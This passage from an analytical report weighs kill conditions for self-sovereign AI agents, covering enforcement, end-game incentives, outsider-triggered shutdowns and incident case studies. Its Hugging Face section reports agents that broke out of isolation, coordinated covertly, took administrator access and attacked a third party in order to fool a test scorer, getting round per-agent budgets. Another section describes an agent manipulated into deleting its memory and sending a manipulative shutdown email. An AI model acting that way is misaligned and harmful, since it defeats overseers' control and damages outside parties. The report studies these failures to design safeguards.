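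The models in the study also learned about the shutdown partway through a task, so the study did not test whether an agent that had known its end date for months would prepare a successor. *ShutdownMod* (2026) could broaden the evidence, since it aims to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test.

### Enforcement without the agent's cooperation

Since a deployer cannot be sure that an agent will accept its end, the safer enforcement points are those that work either way.

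| Enforcement point | Does it work if the agent would rather continue? | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the language model | No | Only an agent that follows them |
| Wrapper or enclave program | Yes, if the agent can neither change it nor act around it | One instance |
| Host | Yes | Every instance on its machines |
| Key service | Yes | Every copy that needs new keys from it |
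| Wallet contract with fixed limits | Yes | Money still in the wallet |
| Model supplier | Yes | Every copy or successor that rents the model through an account the supplier can identify |
| Other outside services | Yes | Every agent that needs them and that they can recognise |

Hosts, suppliers and outside services can stop an agent without its cooperation, but they must be able and willing to act. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain that ability at every site where someone could halt an agentic system.

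To stop a lineage, services must also be able to recognise its members. Ball proposes permanent identifiers for agents, including those with no human owner, so that services could refuse to deal with criminal agents and freeze their assets. If each instance had its own identifier, a new copy would start with a clean record. Services could exclude every copy at once if a whole model family shared an identifier, but they would also exclude well-behaved agents using the same model.

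Outside enforcement can cut off an unwilling agent but cannot make it settle its customers' business first. The deployer should therefore put the routine for closing orders and returning deposits in the program around the model. The wallet contract should also let depositors withdraw their own money after the end date, even if the agent does nothing.

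## How others respond to a known end or a public trigger

If an agent's kill condition is published and attested, everyone who deals with the agent can know when or why it will stop. A customer who pays for a month of service can check that the agent won't expire halfway through, and a lender can insist on repayment before the end date. Neither has to take the deployer's word for it. But people can also use this knowledge to cheat when the other side won't be able to respond, and an outsider who can set off the trigger can choose when the agent stops.

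### Betrayal in the last round

Game theorists study such cheating with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose an agent and a supplier trade once a week. Each cooperates by delivering what it promised and defects by delivering something worthless. The table gives their profits, with the agent's first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
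|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more by defecting whether the supplier cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The same is true for the supplier, so if they trade only once, both defect and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

In repeated trade, a cheated partner can retaliate the following week, which gives both sides a reason to cooperate. But if everyone knows that the agent expires after week ten, nobody can retaliate for cheating in that week, so both sides cheat. In week nine, both expect to be cheated the next week whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier week. If both sides follow it, each earns a total profit of 10 instead of 30.

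Either side may cheat. A supplier who knows that the agent will stop on 1 March can take payment on 27 February, promise delivery within a week and send nothing. By the time the delivery is overdue, the agent will have stopped and can't complain or warn other customers.

### A random end

A deployer can avoid a known last round by making the end random. At the end of each week, the program could stop with a fixed probability. Let δ be the chance of another round, and suppose that both sides cooperate until one defects, after which both defect for ever. A player who always cooperates expects to earn

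3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 5 this week and 1 in each later week, which comes to

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as profitable if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

An agent with a 2 per cent chance of stopping each week has δ = 0.98, far above this threshold. It runs for 50 weeks on average but has a 12 per cent chance of running for more than two years, which may be too long for a deployer who wants to limit harm. A two-year maximum would create a last possible week, so strict backward induction would apply again.

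The deployer must also stop the machine's host from rerunning the random draw until it gets the result it wants. The program could base each draw on the League of Entropy's next public signature, which nobody can predict or redraw.

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared laboratory games that ended at random with games of fixed length. A greater chance of future rounds made people significantly less opportunistic, much as theory predicts.

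### How a little doubt sustains cooperation

Backward induction works only if both players are selfish, each is certain that the other is selfish, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a small doubt is enough to make the argument fail.

Suppose the supplier thinks there is a small chance, ε, that the agent can play only tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. A selfish agent then has a reason to play tit-for-tat too, because a single betrayal would reveal its selfishness and end the supplier's cooperation. The supplier also gains by cooperating for as long as the agent keeps playing tit-for-tat.

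To state their result, Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. On that scale, *a* is the payoff for cheating a cooperative partner and *b* the payoff for being cheated. If the players reach an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both, nobody defects while more than

1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain. The profits in the table give *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5. With ε = 10 per cent, any betrayal must come in the last 63 rounds, however long the game. Over 1,000 trades, at least 937 would be honest. The true number of betrayals may be much lower, since Kreps and colleagues note an example in which the formula allows ten rounds of defection but they expect only one.

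Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in laboratory experiments and found that it predicted behaviour well. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this happens if the number of rounds is even slightly short of common knowledge.

Publishing an agent's rules can remove both kinds of doubt. An attested expiry date makes the number of rounds common knowledge, and code that plainly maximises profit would show that the agent is selfish. In practice nobody can tell from a language model's code whether it is selfish, so some doubt will remain. A deployer could also encourage cooperation by publishing an attested wrapper that forces the agent to play tit-for-tat. The supplier would then do best to cooperate in every week except the last.

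### How language models play

Language models don't all play as the theory predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on cooperation games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them the number of rounds. In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments.

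Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. But the leading models played against fixed programs, some of which always defected, and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with an opponent that had just defected. Its cooperation rate, nearly 100 per cent in the first round, may therefore have fallen more because of its opponents than because of the approaching end. Affonso also ran only one trial of each pairing for these models.

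A partner cannot safely judge an agent by an earlier version of its model. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative over successive versions.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments that ended at random and used the same payoffs as the table above.

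| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Only the 25 per cent chance is below the threshold of one half, and Gemini stopped cooperating at that level, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o-mini became even more cooperative. Successful players in these tournaments gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them, and GPT-4o-mini had no copies left by the third of the five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

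In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that did not know when the game would end cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through all 15 rounds. That fits the theory too, although these were not the same models as in Affonso's games.

### Deposits that outlive the agent

Since partners can't count on an agent's good character, a deployer can give it something to lose after its last trade. A contract outside the agent's control could hold a deposit until 30 days after the end date and use it to pay anyone the agent had cheated. With the payoffs above, cheating a cooperative supplier in the last round gains the agent 5 − 3 = 2. A deposit of more than 2 removes the temptation if the agent is certain to lose it. More generally, the requirement is

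chance of losing the deposit × deposit > gain from cheating

so if only half of betrayals come to light, the deposit must exceed 4. If both sides put down large enough deposits, cooperation is the better choice even in the last round, and backward induction cannot start.

A deposit deters an agent only if losing it counts against the agent's goal. An agent that aims only for the highest balance on 1 March loses nothing by that measure if the contract takes the deposit on 20 March. The deployer could include the refund in the agent's goal, or make the deposit large enough to compensate the victim. A supplier who expected 3 and got 0 needs a payment of 3, which protects the supplier whatever the agent's goal is.

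The deposit also has to cover all the agent's unfinished orders at once. An agent with a $1,000 deposit could take $100 from each of 100 customers on its last day and still be $9,000 ahead after losing the deposit. Its program should therefore refuse new orders once the unfinished ones add up to the deposit.

Somebody must also decide whether the agent has cheated. A smart contract can check that a payment has arrived, but a dispute about the quality of a translation needs an arbitrator who will still be available after the agent has gone. When both sides of a trade are digital assets, a smart contract can avoid such disputes by making both transfers together or not at all.

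### Debts, open trades and custody

Even an honest agent can harm its partners by stopping. A customer who pays for a year of service at the start of January loses ten months if the agent ends on 1 March. A trader who has agreed to sell the agent tokens in April must find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price. Custody is the most dangerous case, because customers permanently lose access to their assets if the agent erases the only keys.

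The law gives deployers little guidance. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A deployer therefore has to write a winding-up rule before launch. It should specify:

- the last day for new business, and a ban on commitments that run past the end date;
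- how the program closes open trades, and over what period;
- who gets paid first, and how creditors share any shortfall;
- who receives the remaining assets and records, and who handles later claims.

The rule for handling a shortfall affects depositors' behaviour well before the end. Suppose an agent owes its depositors $80,000 but has only $60,000. If it pays them in the order they ask, the earliest are paid in full and the last get nothing, so they all have a reason to rush. The agent can prevent this by suspending withdrawals as soon as its assets fall short and then paying everyone 75 cents on the dollar.

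A public end date also lets other traders know when the agent must sell. If it has to sell a large holding of a rarely traded token by 1 March, traders who hold the same token can sell in February and buy it back for less after the agent's sale pushes the price down. The agent can reduce its loss by selling gradually over several months, or by giving the tokens to its depositors instead of selling them.

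An expiry date leaves time for these steps, but a tripwire may stop the agent in the middle of a trade. The deposit, the reserve for closing costs and a way for customers to withdraw their assets themselves should therefore be in place from the first day.

### Triggers that outsiders can cause

Anyone who can set off a trigger can shut the agent down. Perez points out that anyone near an escalator can press its stop button, even without good reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders. That risk is worth taking because a trapped rider needs help from whoever is nearest, and staff can restart the escalator afterwards. Nobody can restart an agent that has erased its keys.

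Outsiders may have reasons to trigger a shutdown deliberately. A competitor might want the agent's customers, someone who owes the agent money might hope to avoid paying, and a trader could bet against the agent's token before shutting it down. Snipers on Spore.fun had a similar power because they could push down an agent's token price. A deliberate attack, unlike an accidental false alarm, can be timed to do the most damage.

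An outsider who can trigger an agent's shutdown can also use that power for extortion. Suppose the agent is worth $50,000 to its investors and triggering the shutdown costs $500. The investors would rather pay $10,000 than lose the agent, but paying doesn't remove the threat, so the extortionist can demand money again. A deployer could write the wallet program so that it can't pay ransoms, but the investors could still pay with their own money.

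### The Parity wallet library

In November 2017, an outsider disabled hundreds of Ethereum wallets by destroying a shared contract, called a library, that they all relied on for their instructions. The software company Parity had designed the wallets so that several owners could jointly approve payments. The library contained a kill function, and Parity had never run the set-up routine that would have given the library an owner.

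According to the security company Sophos, a user called devops199 ran the routine on 6 November and became the owner, apparently thinking the library was an ordinary wallet. The user then called the kill function. In the post-mortem that Sophos quotes, Parity counted 587 blocked wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. Vice reports that Parity valued the ether at about $150 million, roughly half earlier estimates. O'Leary (2017) reports that $98 million of it belonged to Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder.

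Only the library's owner could call the kill function, but anyone could become the owner. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* reports that a GitHub user had recommended in August that Parity run the set-up routine itself. Parity treated this as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update. Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that the company also admitted the freeze would not have happened without the kill function.

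The wallets' owners still had their keys and had done nothing wrong. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2017) said that only a hard fork, a change to the rules of the whole network, could reactivate the library, but Ethereum's users did not agree on one.

Since Ethereum's 2024 upgrade, the same call would leave the library's code in place. However, a false trigger in a key service or monitor could similarly stop all the agents that share it.

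### A shutdown order from a stranger

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents. The agents ran on separate cloud machines and could use email, the chat service Discord and their machines' command lines. One agent, Ash, had an owner called Chris. A researcher who was not Chris changed their display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders.

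Ash refused in the channel where the two had already been talking, because it noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the name as proof. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, personality and tool settings. The researcher also reassigned administrative access.

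Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash "complied with system shutdown", but by their account the chat record shows only that it began preparing a shutdown. The deletion is therefore better documented than the shutdown. An agent that nobody controls might not recover from losing those files either.

Two further cases show that a stranger can manipulate an agent without impersonating its owner. In one, a researcher used a real mistake by Ash to demand increasing amends, until Ash agreed to leave the server. Ash refused to delete its memory file completely. Its owner ended the episode by telling it to stay, but an agent without a controller would have nobody to step in.

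Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a holiday on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent one of those agents a manipulative email. If a kill condition refers to such a document, anyone who can edit the document can change the condition after launch.

### Making a trigger harder to misuse

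Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but the language model would still have to check the ID and act on the result. In a stronger design, a program outside the model would accept a shutdown signal only if it carried a valid signature from a key named at launch. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers can pose as trusted agents if a system lacks strong authentication. As Parity's case shows, the deployer must also make sure before launch that nobody else can take over the authorised role.

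A signature proves who sent a report but not that the report is true. A price feed can carry a signed but false price, just as an official can sign a false proof of death. Requiring several independent sources makes an attack harder.

If anyone may report misconduct, the program can require a deposit that the person loses if the report is false. Suppose a false report has a chance *f* of succeeding, and success is worth *G* to the attacker. The deposit *S* makes the attack unprofitable on average if

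(1 − *f*)*S* > *fG*

A deposit of $2,700 is enough when *f* = 5 per cent and *G* = $50,000, but it could also discourage an honest witness who has little money or doubts that the arbitrators will get the case right. Paying a reward for confirmed reports would help.

A delay gives people time to challenge a trigger or protect themselves. If the Parity library had waited a week before destroying itself, the wallets' owners could presumably have moved their ether. An agent that is doing harm would also get an extra week, so its program should pause it during the delay and allow only withdrawals and the closing of existing trades. The deployer must name at launch the people who will judge challenges, which gives them a limited power to stop the agent.

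Attackers can misuse pauses too, by sending one false report after another until the agent is useless. The program could double the deposit required for a report each time the arbitrators reject one. If the first deposit were $1,000, ten false reports would cost an attacker just over $1 million. The program should also extend the agent's own deadlines by the length of each pause. Otherwise, somebody could pause the agent the day before a payment was due and make it lose its own deposit for paying late.

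## Can conditions written in advance catch real failures?

A deployer can enforce a kill condition perfectly and still have chosen the wrong one. Deployers must choose an expiry date, a cap, a tripwire or a heartbeat rule before the agent has dealt with customers, competitors or anyone who wants to misuse it. Some critics doubt that anyone can make that choice well.

### The foresight objection

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of how the European Union's AI Act applies to agents, that a kill switch tied to certain events works only if somebody can anticipate and specify those events beforehand. But an agent that acts by itself in new situations will often produce events that nobody anticipated. They have a similar doubt about rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier safe state, because an irreversible action may leave no such state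 to return to.

Their opening example shows how odd these events can be. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version later ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A deployer writing rules in advance would be unlikely to anticipate a purchase like the fish.

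Economists have studied the same difficulty in business contracts. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that two parties cannot write a clause for every event that might affect them, so it matters a great deal who may decide in the cases their contract doesn't cover. They called the right to decide in those cases the residual right of control and identified it with ownership. A factory's owner, for example, decides how a machine is used in any situation that the contract with a customer doesn't mention.

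This theory makes the objection stronger. When something unexpected happens under an ordinary contract, the parties can renegotiate, a court can fill the gap, or the owner can decide. A deployer who seals an agent gives up the residual right of control without giving it to anyone else, so the agent keeps running in every situation the kill conditions don't cover.

### Limits that need no prediction

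In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied to the theory of incomplete contracts. They argued that people who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee what those events could be worth to them, and can base a contract on those values. Expiry dates and spending caps apply a similar idea to agents. The deployer doesn't know what will go wrong but can decide how much time and money to put at risk. A rule that closed the vending machine after $500 of losses would have worked even if the deployer had not foreseen the fish.

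The parallel is incomplete, because in Maskin and Tirole's model the parties are still there to describe the event once it has happened. A sealed agent has nobody to do this. It gets only the crude part of the solution, a limit on the total:

greatest possible harm = *r* × *H*

Here *r* is the most harm the agent can do in a day and *H* is its remaining life in days. A shop agent that can lose at most $50 a day can lose at most $1,500 in 30 days, whatever the cause.

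The limit helps little if *r* is very large or unknown. An agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them within minutes, so it would make no difference whether the agent was set to expire in a day or a year. A spending cap doesn't help either, because deleting records costs almost nothing. Here the deployer has to reduce *r* itself, by keeping the records out of the agent's reach or by delaying every deletion for a few days. The deployer still needs to know which things are valuable, but that is easier than foreseeing how an agent might damage them.

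### Seven failures, four mechanisms

The table applies the four mechanisms to seven ways an agent can fail. It assumes that each mechanism works as designed and that the agent has no live off switch.

| Failure | Expiry | Spending cap | Tripwire | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway loop | Ends it, perhaps late | Strong, since costs rise quickly | Strong if it counts repeated actions | Only if a signer notices and stops signing |
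| Slow drift | Strong if a sound agent replaces the old one | Weak, since costs may look normal | Weak, since no single step stands out | Only if signers check the agent's work |
| Lost owner | Strong | Weak if only the balance counts and the agent earns | None | Strong |
| Takeover by an attacker | Limits the attacker's time | Limits the attacker's spending | Catches only the listed acts | Only if a signer notices and stops signing |
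| Profitable wrongdoing | Limits how long it lasts | A lifetime cap ends it eventually, but a starting fund does not | Catches only the listed offences | Weak if signers share the profit |
| Interaction among agents | Works only if all of them expire | Works only if all of them are capped | Weak if each agent passes its own test | Weak |
| Sudden irreversible harm | None | None, unless the harm is expensive | Only if it checks the action beforehand | None |

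Spending caps best handle failures like the $47,000 loop, where the bill was both the harm and the evidence of it. Dead man's switches are meant for agents that have lost their owner. In both cases the deployer needs to foresee only a simple quantity, either the money spent or the time since the owner last responded.

Profitable wrongdoing is harder to catch with conditions written in advance. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for steady revenue may discover that spam or phishing pays better than lawful work, even if nobody designed it to break the law. It could also adjust its methods as it learned what worked. A tripwire written for known frauds would then miss new ones, while the agent's finances seemed to improve. Qu and colleagues expect good alignment training to make this drift less likely but not to rule it out.

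Rules that check each agent separately miss failures caused by agents acting together. Suppose 50 trading agents are each limited to selling $10,000 of a token a day. If they all respond to the same fall in price, they can sell $500,000 in total without any of them breaking its rule. A shared limit would prevent this, but agents launched by different people have no common deployer to set one.

Expiry has some effect on every failure except the last, so it is the best single choice for a deployer who has no idea what will go wrong, though it often takes effect late. Combining mechanisms covers more failures but also causes more false shutdowns. If four independent conditions each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the agent within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent.

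### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Most of this reasoning concerns agents that hardly exist yet. The largest body of evidence on how people have stopped earlier AI systems comes from Perez, who studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. His May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400. Neither model had access to the other's answers.

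The models first classified incidents by whether the AI system was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved differences between their labels using written rules and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count. The 241 stops came from:

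- private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product (76);
- orders from governments and their agencies (58);
- court orders (41);
- platforms or cloud providers cutting the system off (34);
- technical cutoffs inside the system (32).

Launch-time kill conditions belong to the last and smallest group. The group's size doesn't show that they work badly, since most of these systems probably never had one. The larger groups matter more for sealed agents. A company can withdraw a product only if it still controls it, and a court order usually works only if somebody is able to obey it. Without an operator in control, many of the stops that worked in the past would be unavailable. The remaining options would mainly be action by platforms or cloud providers and whatever stops the deployer had built in.

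Among the incidents where no stop occurred, the models classified 340 as having a stop that was available but unused, and 632 as lacking a stop that could have existed. They classified none as impossible to stop in principle. For the 632, Perez recorded whether the legal or institutional authority to stop the system was missing, or the technology to do it.

| Class of incident | Possible but absent stops | Authority missing | Technology missing |
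|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 139 | 92% | 8% |
| Societal harm | 143 | 90% | 10% |
| Informational harm | 286 | 83% | 17% |
| Physical harm | 64 | 20% | 80% |
| Agentic systems, all harms | 35 | 14% | 86% |

American courts used the COMPAS program to predict reoffending. Anyone could technically have switched it off, but no institution had the responsibility and authority to suspend it. In another case, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall because it lacked the technology to detect the danger in time.

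The bottom row seems to support building stops into agents, but most of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved vehicles (15) or robots (8). Only six involved software agents, which is far too few to show what a trading or publishing agent needs.

The method has other weaknesses. The database contains reported failures, so it would rarely include a stop that prevented harm, and the true share of stopped systems is presumably higher than 20 per cent. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60 per cent. Perez checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. He classed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, so the high percentages in the first three rows depend partly on that choice.

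The study also does not test the foresight objection directly, because the models knew how each incident had turned out when they judged whether a stop was feasible. A stop that looks obvious afterwards may have needed a trigger that nobody would have thought to write beforehand.

### The Hugging Face incident against preset rules

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 allows a closer test, because two detailed accounts give dates and times for most of it. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

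OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had solved 198 of the 898. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack's main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

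On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to one of these tests, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and staff then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

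In the new runs, agents reached the internet at 00:06 GMT on 8 July. They first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and began running their own commands there at 16:07 that day. Less than 13 hours after that first foothold, they had administrator access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI got its own decisive alert on 19 July and stopped the tests on 20 July.

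The next table shows roughly when preset conditions would have fired, measured from about 21:00 on 7 July, when the first of the recorded agents started.

| Preset condition | When it would have fired | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expiry after 72 hours | 10 July, 21:00 | Ends the agents under eight hours before the first release of data |
| Shared expiry after 7 days | 14 July, 21:00 | Too late, since Hugging Face had already locked them out |
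| Expiry 24 hours after each agent's own start | From 8 July, 21:00 | Ends the early agents, but later ones can read their messages |
| Budget for each agent | At different times | Ends agents one by one while the others continue |
| Automatic stop on the June alert | 27 June | Ends that run but not the new runs in July |
| Tripwire for any contact with the internet | 8 July, 00:06 | Ends the agents three days before the first release of data, if the monitor detects the contact |
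| Dead man's switch | Never | None, because the staff were present |

A 72-hour limit does well only in hindsight. In early July OpenAI had no obvious reason to choose 72 hours over a week, and it deliberately let some agents work for days. The shared deadline would also have had to cover the additional agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

Each agent already had its own budget, but the agents undermined these limits by working together. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents close to the end of their budgets also took on experiments likely to ruin their own chances, after others persuaded them that they had little to lose. Here a known end did change how agents behaved, although it led them to make sacrifices for the group instead of cheating their partners.

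Smaller budgets could still have helped. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. A rule that ended every attempt after a modest amount of work without success would probably have kept many agents away, even if its author had never imagined a message board. But the evidence is only a correlation, because hard tasks take longer and also give agents more reason to cheat.

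Even if the June alert had automatically stopped the run, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have started in a new run in July. The stop would have changed the outcome only if it had also blocked new runs until someone found and fixed the underlying weakness.

The internet tripwire is the most promising rule in the table. Whoever wrote it would have needed to know only that these agents had no legitimate reason to use the internet, not how they might get there. The monitor would have had to watch both the agents' own connections and the shared services through which they reached the internet. But a self-sovereign agent couldn't work under this rule or under Conitzer's website trigger.

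A heartbeat would have continued throughout, because OpenAI's staff were at work and had approved the restart. The company is now building a rule that combines a tripwire with a dead man's switch, ending a test automatically if a monitor raises an alarm and the staff on call don't respond within a short time. This protects against staff missing an alarm, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when they responded and decided to let the run continue.

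The attack weakened for reasons nobody had planned. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed many of them running out of budget at the same time. The victim, Hugging Face, then shut out the rest. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI, before it knew whose agents they were.

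The clean-up was not easy even though OpenAI had full control of the models. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. A deployer without such control would have had to rely on every copy following its own rule.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days and could not check everything. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read millions of words of transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. The main dates are fairly certain because both accounts largely agree on them, but the agents' reasons are less certain.

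### The DAO: time for a rescue

A preset delay once helped against a failure its designers had not foreseen. The DAO, an investment fund with no managers, ran as a contract on Ethereum and raised about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Investors could leave by moving their share into a new fund, which could not pay anything out for at least 27 days. The delay gave other investors time to join the new fund.

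On 17 June an attacker used a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into one of these new funds. The waiting period applied to the attacker too. Volunteers used the time to move most of the remaining ether to safety, while Ethereum's users argued over the stolen part. Developers first proposed freezing the stolen ether but dropped the plan when they found it would expose the network to attack. On 20 July most of the network adopted a rule change that returned the money to investors.

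Others objected that the contract's code was the agreement and that nobody should rewrite the ledger to suit those who had lost money. They kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

The delay worked without anyone predicting a theft because it applied to every departure, honest or not. It therefore covers a failure that most other conditions can't stop, a sudden transfer that nobody could otherwise reverse. The same reasoning supports delaying an agent's large payments. But a delay prevents a loss only if somebody can act before it ends. The DAO's investors were lucky that enough of the network agreed to act, and a year later the owners of the frozen Parity wallets found that they could not count on such agreement.

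### An override that expires

A deployer could avoid some of these problems by keeping a live off switch for a limited time. For example, a key named in the agent's attested code could stop the agent during the first 90 days. After that, the code would ignore the key, and only the fixed conditions would remain.

The deployer's 90-day override suits faults that appear early, such as a badly written instruction or a price feed that reports cents as dollars. At the failure rate used earlier to illustrate expiry dates, one failure per 100 days, about 59 per cent of agents would fail within the first 90 days, and the deployer could stop them if somebody noticed. The override would not help against slow drift or an attacker who waited until day 91.

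Until it expires, an override key also brings back the distrust that led builders to give up control. To reduce that distrust, builders should limit the key to stopping the agent and returning deposits to their owners. Cautious customers could wait until the override had expired, but they would then join when nobody could correct a fault any more. The expiry must also be impossible to postpone, or a deployer who found the power useful would be tempted to keep extending it, as Congress did with the Patriot Act.

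### Conditions that a group can change

Designers could also let a group amend the kill conditions after launch, with a delay before each change takes effect. For example, depositors might vote to lower a cap or add a tripwire, and the change would take effect two weeks later, so anyone who disliked it could withdraw first. This returns the residual right of control to somebody and lets people write a rule for an event after seeing it happen.

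The delay that protects the minority also slows repairs. In September 2021 an approved update to Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, began paying some users far too many tokens. Compound's developers knew about the fault but couldn't fix it immediately, because any correction had to go through a process lasting about a week. Tens of millions of dollars' worth of tokens were at risk during the wait.

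A deployer could reduce this problem by letting changes that restrict the agent, such as a lower cap, take effect at once, while delaying those that give it more freedom or a longer life. But a group that can immediately impose a cap of zero has a live off switch, so it would need an honest majority. The voters must also have an interest in stopping harm. Investors who profit from an agent's fraud will not vote to stop it, and the victims usually have no vote.

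### Refusing full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. Their scale has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code.

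Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, news reports and research, and weighed the benefits and risks of each level of autonomy against values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more independent agent needs less help from its user, but errors also spread further. An error that would mislead one reader of a chatbot's answer can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool and then build later steps on the result. They conclude that people should keep some control and prefer semi-autonomous systems.

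The argument against building an agent is strongest for sudden irreversible harm, which none of the four mechanisms reliably prevents and not building the agent does. But the review supports its claim about risk mainly with reasoning and examples, and does not measure how much harm agents at each level have done.

Their definition of full autonomy also doesn't pick out the agents that nobody can stop. A coding assistant that writes and runs programs while an engineer watches could count as fully autonomous. A sealed trading agent with three fixed tools could fall one level lower, even though nobody can turn it off. To cover both, a rule against full autonomy would have to consider who can stop an agent as well as what it can do.

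Qu and colleagues expect law and liability to reduce the number of self-sovereign agents but not to stop anonymous or ideological builders from launching them. A builder who ignores a ban is also unlikely to add an expiry date. Refusing to launch such agents and fixing conditions in advance therefore appeal to much the same builders, those willing to limit what they release, and neither protects anyone from other builders.

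### Identifying and excluding agents

In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball assumes instead that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would shut well-behaved agents out of lawful work and push them towards crime, much as he thinks the war on drugs worsened the drug trade. He proposes permanent identifiers so that businesses and authorities could exclude only the agents that had committed crimes.

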